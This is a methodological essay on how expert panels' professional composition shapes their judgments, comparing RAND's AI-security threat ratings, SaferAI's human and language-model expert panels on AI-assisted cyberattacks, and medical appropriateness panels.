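The choice of experts also affected which attacks the panel rated. The 2026 list has 44 vectors, and the researchers count six of them as new. They identified these six in consultation with experts who called for defences with no equivalent in the protection of weights. The six are poisoned training data, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside, reading over someone's shoulder, the knowledge of former employees, and elicitation, in which a spy draws information out of someone through seemingly innocent conversation. A panel of network engineers might not have proposed all of these.

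The researchers also used their own experience of AI security, threat modelling and intelligence operations to write the list. They later asked the participants and people who attended the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, to comment on the draft. The Forum attendees looked for missing, redundant or misplaced items. They had some influence on the result, but the table of 20 participants does not include them.

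### Yes-or-no answers and missing scores

In 2024, the experts estimated a probability. In 2026, participants rated each attack as feasible or not, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also write that the experts rated each attack from 1 to 5, using an adapted version of the 2024 method. The two descriptions are consistent only if the 1-to-5 ratings are the converted results.

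The conversion changes what a score means, because a converted score measures how many experts called an attack feasible. If all 20 experts think an attack has a 30 per cent chance of success, it scores 2 on the 2024 scale. With yes-or-no answers, the same attack gets the highest score if they all consider those odds good enough to call it feasible, and the lowest if none of them do. A converted score of 3 may mean that half the panel was sure the attack would work and the other half was sure it would not.

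Yes-or-no answers also reduce the influence of a few people with strong opinions. Suppose the three human intelligence experts put an attack's chance of success at 90 per cent and the other 17 participants put it at 10 per cent. The average is 22 per cent, which is a 2 on the 2024 scale. As a yes-or-no vote, it is three in favour and 17 against, or 15 per cent. The researchers do not specify whether they divided the share of yes answers into five equal bands, but if they did, the score would be 1. If ten of the 20 participants were human intelligence experts, the vote would be 50 per cent and the score 3, so when professions disagree this completely, the score depends on how many seats each one has.

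The researchers also used the panel's ratings to calculate "gap scores", which compare an attacker's perceived capability with the perceived strength of the measures against it. They used these scores to find levels that were too weak or too strong. A profession's habits of mind can affect both parts of this comparison. A defender who trusts the company's systems may rate the attack at 2 and the protection at 4, while an intelligence officer who has defeated such systems may rate the attack at 4 and the protection at 2. If the gap is a simple subtraction, the defender's ratings give a two-point surplus of protection and the officer's give a two-point shortfall. Their gap scores then differ by four points while their attack ratings differ by only two, so gap scores could be even more sensitive to the mix of professions than the feasibility scores.

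Readers cannot check any of this, because the 2026 study does not print the scores. Its chapter on attacks refers to Appendix D for the full results, but Appendix D is about compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that no employee knows them all. None of its eight tables contains feasibility ratings or gap scores. The 2024 study does print scores, but not by profession, so neither study shows how far the scores differed between the professions that disagreed in 2026. The missing ratings would also be dated by now, because participants gave them about 14 months before publication.

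### The dispute over physical protection

That disagreement is the clearest sign in either study that professional background affects expert advice. It concerned advanced physical protection, such as soundproofing, defences against side channels, and closed facilities shielded to keep in signals from equipment. Some experts with backgrounds in traditional cybersecurity questioned whether these measures were necessary or worth the cost. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that experts with backgrounds in the intelligence community "mostly considered these measures to be essential" against state attackers.

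They do not give the numbers behind "some" and "mostly", and the words allow for very different results. Suppose that 12 participants came from cybersecurity and four from intelligence. If three of the 12 had doubts and the other nine were in favour, and three of the four intelligence experts called the measures essential, support would be 75 per cent in both groups. If ten of the 12 had doubts and the other two were in favour, as were all four intelligence experts, support would be 17 per cent in one group and 100 per cent in the other. Readers also cannot tell how many people were in each group, since the table of participants has no category for a background in intelligence.

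The dispute was also about what companies should do, which is a separate question from how feasible the attacks are. Two experts could agree that a foreign state can bug a meeting room and still disagree about whether a company should spend millions to prevent it. So the dispute does not prove that the two groups would have given different feasibility scores, though doubts that a measure is necessary may well come from doubts that the attack is feasible.

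Past operations support the intelligence side. In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which the Americans did not discover until 1952. In 2004, Australian agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and planted listening devices in the cabinet room during negotiations over an oil treaty. Listening devices are also better suited to stealing training techniques than weights, because a few overheard sentences can give away a technique, while a microphone cannot pick up terabytes of weights.

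The doubters can reply that the victims in both cases were governments, and that the study's participants found much cheaper routes into a company. The participants rated exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees as feasible routes even for amateurs. A state can use these too, and has little need to bug a building while they are open. But RAND's 2024 team warned that strong protection against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another, so a company that closes the cheap routes may still be vulnerable to a state willing to use an expensive one.

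Each group's experience could explain its position without making it correct. Intelligence officers know of operations that others do not, which is a good reason to listen to them. But they have also worked in shielded buildings because their agencies require it, and may regard such buildings as normal. Cybersecurity experts may know more about what a company can afford and less about what a microphone can pick up. The researchers kept the disputed measures and put them in the two highest of their five security levels, which they designed to protect against state attackers. They do not explain whether the intelligence experts persuaded the others or the researchers decided for themselves.

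The researchers did anticipate that participants' backgrounds might influence their judgments. One of their codes for tagging the notes and transcripts, "personal interest", marks places where a participant's background, expertise or motivation seemed to determine how much importance they gave to an issue. The researchers could have used this code and the role codes to count how often each profession raised its own subject, but they published the codes' definitions without any counts.

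Even a count would need careful interpretation. When a hardware specialist stresses hardware attacks, an analyst may not be able to tell from the transcript whether the cause is knowledge, enthusiasm or the hope of future work. A specialist who plays down the risk in their own field would be more informative, as would a profession whose members rate another profession's subject higher than their own.

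### Human intelligence in both studies

Participants in the 2026 study consistently treated human intelligence as the most important threat. The researchers count among the major risks employees who unintentionally give away information in casual conversation, at conferences or at social events. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write in their summary that participants rated human intelligence and other threats outside computing as highly feasible for every class of attacker. In the 2024 study, by contrast, bribery and candidate placement scored 1 for the two weakest classes.

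The panels differed too. Human intelligence specialists held 15 per cent of the seats in 2026, while insider-threat experts held 6 per cent in 2024. Several other things also changed between the studies, so the higher scores may not be due to the added specialists.

| | RAND, 2024 | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Model weights | Algorithmic secrets |
| Experts | 32 | 20 |
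| Specialists in insiders or human intelligence | 2 (6%) | 3 (15%) |
| Attack vectors | 38 | 44 |
| Ordinary hacking | 15 (39%) | 10 (23%) |
| Specific to AI | 5 (13%) | 5 (11%) |
| People, physical access, suppliers, unusual routes | 18 (47%) | 29 (66%) |
| Form of answer | Estimated chance of success | Yes or no, converted to five points |
| Scores published | Yes | No |
| Results by profession | None | One disagreement, without numbers |

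The change of asset alone could explain the difference. An amateur with $1,000 has little hope of bribing an employee to copy a huge, closely guarded file, but might overhear a useful idea at a party. The list of human intelligence methods also now includes former employees and elicitation, which take much less skill and money than planting a job candidate, so participants who rated human intelligence highly in 2026 were partly rating easier attacks. The new answer format could also have raised the scores, if participants said yes to attacks they would have given a 15 per cent chance.

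The three human intelligence specialists could have had only a limited effect on the vote. If all 20 participants voted, the specialists controlled 15 percentage points of the result. A score of 4 on a scale with five equal bands needs more than 60 per cent, or at least 13 votes, so at least ten other participants must have said yes to any attack that reached a 4. Concern about insiders was also widespread in the 2024 study, which had only two specialists on its panel. Security engineers and managers seem to worry about threats from people without prompting from intelligence specialists, although nobody outside the team can tell how many of those engineers and managers had once worked in intelligence.

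## Other expert panels on AI and cyber attacks

If two panels gave different scores, part of the gap would be chance, because any two groups of experts differ somewhat. RAND's studies cannot show how large that part is, since each used a single panel. A small 2025 study by SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, gives some idea of its size. SaferAI asked experts how much AI helps criminals attack companies, and divided them into two groups that answered the same questions separately.

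### Two groups with one question

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, gave experts a scenario in which a crime group sends targeted deceptive emails to a large American company in the S&P 500, gets into its systems and installs malware. The experts estimated the chance that the criminals would succeed in developing and deploying the malware, assuming the emails had worked and the criminals had help from a language model. The researchers told the experts that the chance without AI was 25 per cent, a figure professional forecasters had produced for another study.

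The experts also needed to know how capable the language model was. The researchers showed them five puzzles from Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and asked them to assume, for each one in turn, that it was the hardest the model could solve. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest puzzle and 5.5 hours to solve the hardest.

The researchers invited 20 people who knew about both cybersecurity and AI. Eleven accepted, but two could not attend and two left after an hour. The researchers later discarded the answers of two others, who had misunderstood the question. That left five complete sets of answers and partial answers from the two who left early. Nine participants agreed to be named. Two worked for the technology company Cisco, two for the French research institute Inria and two for the UK's AI Security Institute. The other three worked for CISA, a think tank and a security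 firm. One of the Inria participants, Pierre-François Gimenez, is also one of the paper's five authors. None of the nine gave a police force or an intelligence service as their employer, though some may have worked for one earlier.

The researchers put colleagues from the same organisation into different groups and made sure that each group had members from the public and the private sector. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to give a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it with their group and two and a half minutes to revise it. These are the averages of the revised estimates, calculated from the individual answers that the researchers published:

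| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 14 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 9 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 25 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 34 |

The average gap is 16.6 points. On RAND's five-point scale, Group A's estimate for the hardest puzzle would be a 4 and Group B's would be a 2. Group A had four members and Group B had three for the first two puzzles, and each group had one fewer after that.

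Group A argued that many crime groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B argued that each puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware has to deal with many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. Both arguments are sensible, and knowing how to solve the puzzles is not enough to tell which is right.

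Much of the gap between the groups probably arose in the discussions. Before any discussion, six of the seven experts put the chance for the easiest puzzle between 25 and 35 per cent. The seventh said 75 per cent and then changed it to 30. After each group had discussed that puzzle, everyone in Group A gave a first estimate of at least 35 per cent for the next one, while everyone in Group B gave at most 30. On the hardest puzzle, one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about its difficulty and more about how well it represented a real network. However, the easiest puzzle gave the experts little reason to move from the 25 per cent they had been given, so the groups may have disagreed from the start without showing it.

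Chance could also have put like-minded people together. Suppose the seven experts had fixed opinions and the researchers divided them at random into groups of four and three. In two of the 35 possible divisions, everybody in one group gives a higher estimate than everybody in the other, a probability of about 6 per cent. With five experts in groups of three and two, as in the last three rounds, the probability is 20 per cent. Murray and colleagues consider the groups too small for statistical conclusions.

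Professional background is the least supported explanation. The researchers deliberately gave the groups a similar mix of sectors and employers, and they did not publish who was in which group. The groups' professions could still have differed, because two or three people cannot represent six professions. The departures and discarded answers could also have upset any balance. A difference in background may therefore have contributed, but the published answers do not show that it did.

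The study's two groups had averages 17 points apart, although the organisers had tried to make the groups alike. Researchers measuring the effect of panel composition could therefore find the same gap between five defenders and five intelligence officers and wrongly attribute it to their professions.

### Nine experts and a ransomware attack

SaferAI's larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), modelled nine kinds of attack using RAND's attacker classes. The attackers range in capability from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments (OC1) to a leading state that steals weapons designs from a defence contractor (OC5). For each attack, the researchers calculated the expected yearly loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the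 damage. They then estimated how much AI would raise that loss.

A human panel estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine attacks, in which a small crime syndicate (OC3) extorts money from a company with 75 to 250 employees by stealing and encrypting its data. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They looked for people with an established record in the field or experience with similar studies, and they call the panel a convenience sample, meaning its members were easy to recruit. They don't give the members' professions in their description of the panel, so readers cannot tell how many had attacked networks and how many had defended them.

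Other experts influenced the study before the panel answered anything. Four cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds helped the researchers choose the nine attacks. One expert reviewed the estimates of each attack's success and damage without AI, and the researchers usually accepted the corrections. The panel's estimates started from these figures, so one reviewer's opinion could affect all nine members' answers.

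Each member made 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. For each, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. After the first round, they discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and then answered again. They did not have to agree, because the researchers combined the final answers mathematically. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, the researchers let the experts answer in their own time over a longer period because there were so many estimates.

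The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as how many criminals would attack or how much a victim would lose, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the assumed AI became more capable.

Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the panel's average also reported more uncertainty. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's range and the distance of the best guess from the average. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts gave narrow ranges even when almost nobody agreed with them. These experts may have been overconfident, or they may have had rare and relevant experience, and the panel's average doesn't show which. Some answers do look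 like mistakes. One expert estimated a value three times lower than the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

The workshop arguments show that a single attack requires many kinds of knowledge. When the panel discussed the number of attackers, some experts said that technical skill was not the main obstacle for a would-be extortionist. Criminal groups that lend out their malware choose whom to work with, and one such group, LockBit, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Someone who studies criminal markets would know this, but someone who only tests networks might not. The panel also discussed technical questions about moving through a victim's network, such as whether a capable model could replace hours of trial and error without setting off alarms.

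The experts disagreed strongly about whether a model that is good at hacking would also get more victims to pay a ransom. Some thought it could find more valuable data to threaten people with, or write more persuasive messages in a foreign language. Others replied that payment depends on company policy and that the police have professional negotiators. Many found it hard to infer anything about negotiation from hacking puzzles. A ransom negotiator would have had direct experience of this, but recruiting cybersecurity experts does not guarantee that a panel includes one.

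### Panels of simulated experts

Because human experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues used a language model to estimate the effect of AI on the other eight attacks. They wrote descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different skills and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as each of them. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

To test this method, they also ran the simulated panel on the ransomware attack and compared its estimates with those of the nine people. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. The simulated estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. These differences compound because the model multiplies its factors. If two factors were each 70 per cent lower, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of what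 it would otherwise be. In some comparisons, the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk was more than ten times the simulated panel's.

The eight attacks without a human panel include the only one in which a state steals secrets. Of all the attacks, this is the closest to stealing an AI developer's weights. The simulated panel estimated that the AI available in 2025 would reduce the expected damage from it. The researchers attribute this to the simulated experts' judgment that AI tools would hinder skilled spies, and to small decreases in several factors that multiplied into a large one. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average further. A human panel might have rejected this result or found a good reason for it.

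Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, went further and ran entire Delphi studies with language models as both the experts and the mediator who summarises their answers between rounds. Repeating SaferAI's first study this way with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69, far less than a human panel would cost. Fritz also worked on SaferAI's December study.

The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates were on average 5.0 points from Group A's, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. Group A had only three or four people, and the GPT-5.1 panel must have been at least 11.6 points from Group B. A panel run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from Group A and tended to give higher estimates. If its estimates were higher for every puzzle, it was about 29 points from Group B. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so agreement with Group A is not evidence of accuracy.

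Lorenz and Fritz also tested their simulated panels on questions with known answers. They gave the panels the scores of several AI systems on three hacking tests and asked them to predict the score of a system they had left out. For the two main models, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the tests, the correlation fell to -0.22 on Cybench and -0.40 on CyberGym. The predictions were good because the models had relevant information, and no one has comparable data on how often foreign agencies manage to bribe engineers.

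Results in other fields were mixed. Lorenz and Fritz used two simulated panels to repeat a study in which 22 experts had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. For 2050 with strong warming, both simulated panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, while the human experts' median was 120. For 2300, the two simulated medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

### Personas and missing professions

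A panel without an intelligence officer could ask a language model to play one. Lorenz and Fritz used five personas for cyber attacks: a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst who had worked in the intelligence community, and a compliance officer. None was an offensive operator or an insider-threat specialist, but the experiments give little reason to think that adding those two personas would help.

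Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five professions with five identical superforecasters and repeated the malware study. The panel's estimates changed by an average of 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 points with Opus 4.1, so giving the simulated experts different professions made little difference. On the ransomware attack, they compared the effect of changing the persona with the effect of changing the model:

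| What differed between two simulated experts | Difference in the first round | Difference after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Persona, with the same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Model, with the same persona | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

The personas hardly changed the models' estimates but had more effect on their written explanations. GPT-5.1 referred to its supposed role or background in 19 per cent of its explanations and Opus 4.1 in 10 per cent, while the nine human experts never mentioned theirs. A reader could easily think that several professions had contributed.

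A mistake about the ransomware attack shows how this affects a panel. The experts' worksheet gave 30 per cent as the share of victims who pay and $550,000 as the average payment among them. The next question was about the size of a ransom when a victim pays, and the human experts answered it that way. In both simulated panels, four of the five personas mistakenly multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. In the Opus panel, only the defensive specialist read the question correctly and started near $550,000. After the mediator reported that one estimate was much higher than the rest, the specialist cut its estimate for the least capable AI from $575,000 to $275,000.

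After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, every persona's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6 per cent of $550,000. They could easily fix the problem because the human panel had already shown them that something was wrong. If they had used the simulated panel to replace people they could not recruit, they would have seen four personas agree and might have mistaken this for a consensus.

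If the errors of five personas had a correlation of 0.9, the panel would count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent judges. This correlation is an assumption, but the small differences between personas suggest that the real one is high. Using several models would add variety, but the result would then depend on which models the researchers pick. The GPT-5.1 panel's median estimate of how many criminals would carry out the ransomware attack with the help of the most capable AI was 27, compared with 175 for the Opus 4.1 panel and 30 for the human panel.

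A persona also cannot add the secret experience that makes an intelligence officer valuable on a panel. A language model has learned mainly from published text, so when it plays an intelligence officer, it can draw on memoirs, court cases and news reports that the rest of the panel could also read. It might still remind engineers of a well-known method they had overlooked, which would help with the list of attacks but is a weak basis for a score.

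A proper check would compare professions instead of whole panels. Researchers could ask real defenders and real intelligence officers the same questions, give a language model both personas, and see whether the gap between the personas matches the gap between the people. If the real officers rated candidate placement 30 points higher than the defenders did, but the simulated officer rated it 2 points higher than the simulated defender, the persona would have failed, even if the simulated panel's average was close to the human one. The two studies compared simulated and human panels on attacks through computers, so their results cannot show whether a simulated intelligence officer would pass this test.

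### Whom each study asked, and about what

The human panels were also not fully independent of one another. Asher Brass, Omer Nevo and Adam Swanda took part in SaferAI's first study and later helped write the December study. Brass, listed there as Brass Gershovich, also appears to be the lead researcher of RAND's 2026 study. If these studies reached similar conclusions, that could be partly because the same people influenced them.

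RAND's and SaferAI's results cannot be compared directly because the researchers asked different questions. RAND's experts rated whether an attack would bring somebody closer to an average technology company's secrets. SaferAI's first panel estimated one step of an attack on a very large company, after the criminals had got in, and its second panel considered a ransom attack on a small company. Group B's 38 per cent and a RAND score of 2 fall in the same range but measure different things. Neither of SaferAI's human panels considered bribery, planted employees or break-ins, the subjects on which RAND's experts disagreed most.

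| Panel | Year | Backgrounds | Question | Main judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2024 | 32 people from AI companies, government and the security industry, including two insider-threat experts | How feasible are 38 attacks that help to steal model weights? | Broad agreement on ordinary hacking, wide disagreement on human intelligence and state attackers |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | 2026 | 20 people, mostly in security engineering, security leadership, hardware and human intelligence | Which of 44 attacks on algorithmic secrets are feasible? | Human intelligence is the most important threat |
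| Murray and colleagues, first study | 2025 | Nine participants from government bodies, research institutes, a think tank and companies | How likely is a crime group to succeed with malware if AI helps? | 30 to 35% with the AI of the time and 40 to 65% with AI that solves the whole test, against 25% without AI |
| Murray and colleagues, December study | 2025 | Nine cybersecurity experts, professions not given | How much does AI increase the harm from ransomware attacks on small companies? | The harm rises as AI becomes more capable, with most disagreement about numbers |
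| Lorenz and Fritz | 2026 | Five personas, run on different language models | The same questions as in both of SaferAI's studies | Mostly close to the human panels on probabilities, but not on numbers of attackers and attempts |

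## The same question put to differently composed panels

None of these panels can show how members' professions affect a score, because each answered different questions or worked under different conditions. A proper test would put the same questions, at the same time, to panels that differ only in their members' professions. Nobody appears to have published such a test for attacks on AI developers. The nearest work comes from medicine, where researchers have spent decades asking panels of doctors when a treatment is worth giving. These panels often include both doctors who perform a procedure and doctors who don't, so the researchers could check whether those who perform it rate it more favorably.

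RAND's health researchers helped devise one of the best-studied methods with the University of California, Los Angeles. Paul Shekelle, a doctor who led a RAND project on back pain, explains it in Dynamic Chiropractic's *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low Back Pain*. A research team reviews the evidence and writes a long list of indications, detailed descriptions of patients who might have the procedure. Nine experts privately rate each indication from 1 (highly inappropriate) to 9 (highly appropriate). They then meet, discuss the group's ratings and privately rate each indication again.

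### Chiropractors alone and in mixed company

*Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, Adams and Shekelle, 1995) compared two panels, run by RAND in 1990 and 1991, that judged the use of spinal manipulation, a hands-on treatment, for low back pain. One panel included both medical doctors and chiropractors, and the other included only chiropractors. Both panels were more likely to rate an indication inappropriate than appropriate, but the all-chiropractor panel was more likely than the mixed one to rate an indication appropriate. Coulter and colleagues concluded that people who use a procedure are more likely to approve of it than people who do not.

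The two panels were less different in makeup than they sound. Three members of the mixed panel were chiropractors. The others were two orthopaedists, an osteopath, an internist, a neurologist and a family doctor who had trained in manipulation. At least four of the nine had therefore trained in the treatment, and a panel with no such members might have differed more from the all-chiropractor panel.

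The mixed panel rated 112 of 1,550 indications (7 per cent) appropriate, 924 (60 per cent) inappropriate and the other 514 equivocal. The sorting rule gives small groups a good deal of power. The researchers discard the highest and lowest of the nine ratings and take the median of the remaining seven. If the median is between 7 and 9, the indication is appropriate, unless one of the seven ratings is between 1 and 3. In that case the panel counts as disagreeing, and the indication is equivocal.

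Suppose seven members rate an indication at 8 and two rate it at 2. The median is 8, but one rating of 2 remains after the discards, so the result is "equivocal". If two people who agreed with the majority replaced the sceptics, the result would be "appropriate". It takes two dissenters to prevent an "appropriate" result in this case, so a panel that excludes the sceptical professions can approve more indications even if the typical member's opinion is the same.

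Any two members could also veto a classification of inappropriate by rating the indication 7 or higher. So for each of the 924 inappropriate indications, at least two of the three chiropractors must have given a rating of 6 or lower, which shows how much the professions had in common. Many of these cases were probably easy to judge, since the list included patients with spinal tumours and fresh fractures.

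Discussion brought the members of the mixed panel closer together. By the researchers' definitions, agreement rose from 12 to 36 per cent of the indications between the first and last rounds, and disagreement fell from 37 to 12 per cent. A RAND panel of cardiologists and heart surgeons ended up disagreeing on 18 per cent of the indications for bypass operations and angioplasty, which widens blocked arteries. Shekelle was surprised that orthopaedists and chiropractors disagreed less than two kinds of heart specialist.

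The study has only one panel of each kind, which is the weakness that SaferAI's two groups exposed. Another nine chiropractors might have been stricter, or another mixed panel more lenient. The panels also met in different years. Evidence that people favour the procedures they perform is stronger when it comes from many comparisons.

### Surgeons and other doctors

*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 studies that compared people within a panel and 30 that compared the results of two or more panels. Practitioners who perform a procedure tended to rate it as more appropriate than those who do not. Hutchings and Raine found no clear pattern in the differences between countries, and little general evidence of how characteristics of participants and groups other than specialty influence a panel's judgments.

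The review also found that people who had to meet a set of performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than people from other groups. This second pattern may matter as much for security as the first. A clinician may therefore judge a treatment generously and a rule they must follow harshly, and both opinions suit the clinician's own working life.

*Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Surgery* (Herrin and Ballard, 1994) compares the ratings of three vascular (blood vessel) surgeons and six other doctors on a panel about surgery for a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. Across 782 indications, the surgeons rated the appropriateness of surgery 5.1 on average, and the other doctors rated it 4.5. When the two groups rated whether surgery was necessary, their averages across 221 indications were 6.8 and 5.8.

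The panel as a whole would have averaged about 4.7 on appropriateness, which hides the split. According to the study, summary ratings may disguise marked disagreement between well-defined groups. RAND's published security scores have the same limitation.

The study found these differences statistically significant, but three surgeons is a very small sample. A test can show that these three gave higher ratings than these six without showing that vascular surgeons in general would. Counting each of the 782 ratings as separate evidence makes the sample look huge, but a surgeon who is generous about one patient is likely to be generous about the next. A better study would need more surgeons rather than more indications.

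### Twenty groups of clinicians

In *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics on formal consensus development* (2007), Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues criticised much of the earlier research for this mistake and reported a larger experiment in England, with 346 clinicians in 20 groups. Ten groups contained only general practitioners (GPs), and ten were roughly half GPs and half mental health professionals. Sixteen groups met in person, and the other four worked by post. The researchers invited random samples of clinicians rather than recognised experts, though few accepted.

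Each participant rated 64 statements about four treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). One statement was that cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that tries to change patterns of thought and behaviour, is a good option for a patient with irritable bowel syndrome and signs of depression. Participants first rated the statements alone, then saw their group's answers and rated again. The groups that met discussed the answers before the second rating.

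The researchers analysed the answers with a regression, a calculation that separates several influences on a result. It starts from a reference person, a 45-year-old female mental health professional rating cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue. It then estimates how much the rating rises or falls if the participant is a GP, a man or ten years older, or if the treatment is different. It also adjusts for each participant's tendency to rate everything high or low, so that one person's 64 answers are not treated as 64 independent opinions.

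Profession had the largest effect. The next table shows the gap between a mental health professional and a GP in the same group for chronic fatigue syndrome, calculated from the regression's published coefficients.

| Treatment | Who rated it higher | Gap in the first round | Gap in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | Mental health professionals | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |
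| Behavioural therapy | Mental health professionals | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| Brief psychodynamic interpersonal therapy | GPs | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Antidepressants | GPs | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

Carpenter and colleagues think these differences reflect the participants' professional experience. This fits the pattern of performers favouring their own treatments, since GPs routinely prescribe antidepressants. Psychodynamic therapy, another talking treatment, is a less clear case because neither profession had much experience of it, though some GPs said they used some of its principles in everyday practice. Age and sex had smaller effects, which the researchers thought would matter only at the margin.

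Seeing the group's answers did little to narrow the gaps between professions. In the second round, participants moved about 0.3 points towards their group's median for every point they had differed from it in the first. That alone would shrink a gap of 1.2 points to about 0.8, but the mental health professionals' support for cognitive behavioural therapy also rose slightly more than the GPs' did, so a gap of 1.0 remained. On psychodynamic therapy, the gap widened because the mental health professionals became less favourable while the GPs' average hardly changed. A workshop like RAND's may therefore leave much of the difference between professions in place.

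The form of the feedback can also make a difference. In three randomised trials of Delphi questionnaires, some participants saw each stakeholder group's answers separately, and others saw only their own group's. Differences between the groups were smaller among those who saw every group's answers. MacLennan, Kirkham and Williamson (2017), in *A randomized trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, found no such effect where participants largely agreed from the beginning. Neither result shows whether the closer answers were also better.

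Carpenter and colleagues found that the make-up of a group had no significant overall effect on its ratings. In their interpretation, GPs in mixed groups gave ratings similar to those of GPs in GP-only groups. If so, a panel's mix of professions matters mainly because of the opinions its members already hold, and few members change their opinions after working with another profession.

The mix may still affect the result despite this finding. The regression measures each rating relative to the median of the participant's own group, so an opinion shared by all the GPs in a GP-only group disappears from the calculation. The regression could therefore easily miss a difference between the medians of GP-only and mixed groups. For the same reason, the table probably understates the gaps between the professions.

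A further analysis of the sixteen groups that met in person found no more disagreement within mixed groups than within GP-only groups. An organiser therefore cannot infer from modest disagreement on a panel that it includes the relevant professions. Ten defenders could disagree with each other as much as a panel of five defenders and five intelligence officers, yet have a different average judgement.

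The experiment also measured how much individuals vary within a profession. After adjusting for profession, age and sex, participants' personal tendencies to rate high or low had a standard deviation (typical spread) of about 0.8 points. If the aneurysm panel's doctors varied as much, the average of three doctors and the average of six would typically differ by about 0.55 points even if all nine had the same profession. The surgeons' lead of 0.6 on appropriateness is hardly larger than that, but their lead of 1.0 on necessity is harder to explain by chance.

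One person can change a panel's result. *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness of spinal manipulation* describes a panel that gave lower ratings at its in-person meeting than in the questionnaire completed at home, and rated more scenarios inappropriate. This happened because one panellist, who had consistently given higher ratings than the others, could not attend the meeting. A researcher who did not check for this might have attributed the change to the discussion or the mix of professions.

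### Which panel was right

Practitioners may rate a procedure higher because they are biased or because they know how well it works. Disagreement between panels cannot show which explanation is right. In medicine, researchers can sometimes check the ratings against trials and years of patient follow-up.

The sixteen English groups that met in person agreed with the research evidence on 51 per cent of 192 scenarios. GP-only groups agreed with it more often than mixed groups, which included mental health specialists. Groups were also more likely to agree with the evidence if they had received a review of the research, or if the evidence matched what clinicians already believed.

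Another comparison checked the ratings of an American and a Dutch panel against a decision model, which calculates whether to treat a patient from the probabilities and values of the possible outcomes. Both panels rated the same indications for angioplasty. The Americans rated about 1 per cent of them inappropriate and the Dutch 37 per cent. The Dutch panel agreed with the model on 92 per cent of cases and the American panel on 63 per cent, but the model also depends on what its builders assumed.

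Neither result supports leaving the practitioners out. The mental health professionals may have learned something from patients that the research evidence lacked, and the generalists may have followed the literature because they had little experience to weigh against it. Hutchings and Raine prefer panels from several specialties because they can consider a wider range of opinions. This is an argument about fairness and coverage, and their review gives no evidence that mixed panels are more accurate.

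### From operations to break-ins

The medical pattern should apply most directly to the choice of protective measures. A panel that rates a treatment as appropriate is recommending it, and the security experts made a similar judgement about whether a company needed shielded rooms. Intelligence agencies use such rooms, but ordinary companies rarely do. The intelligence experts mostly favoured them and the doubts came from cybersecurity experts, as the medical studies would suggest.

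AI developers' staff resemble the people who had to meet performance criteria. They would have to work with fewer access permissions and slower data transfers, which gives them a reason to be critical of such rules. They also know better than anyone else how much of a burden the rules would be. RAND's experts disagreed about both measures, but the 2024 report does not record which side the developers' employees took.

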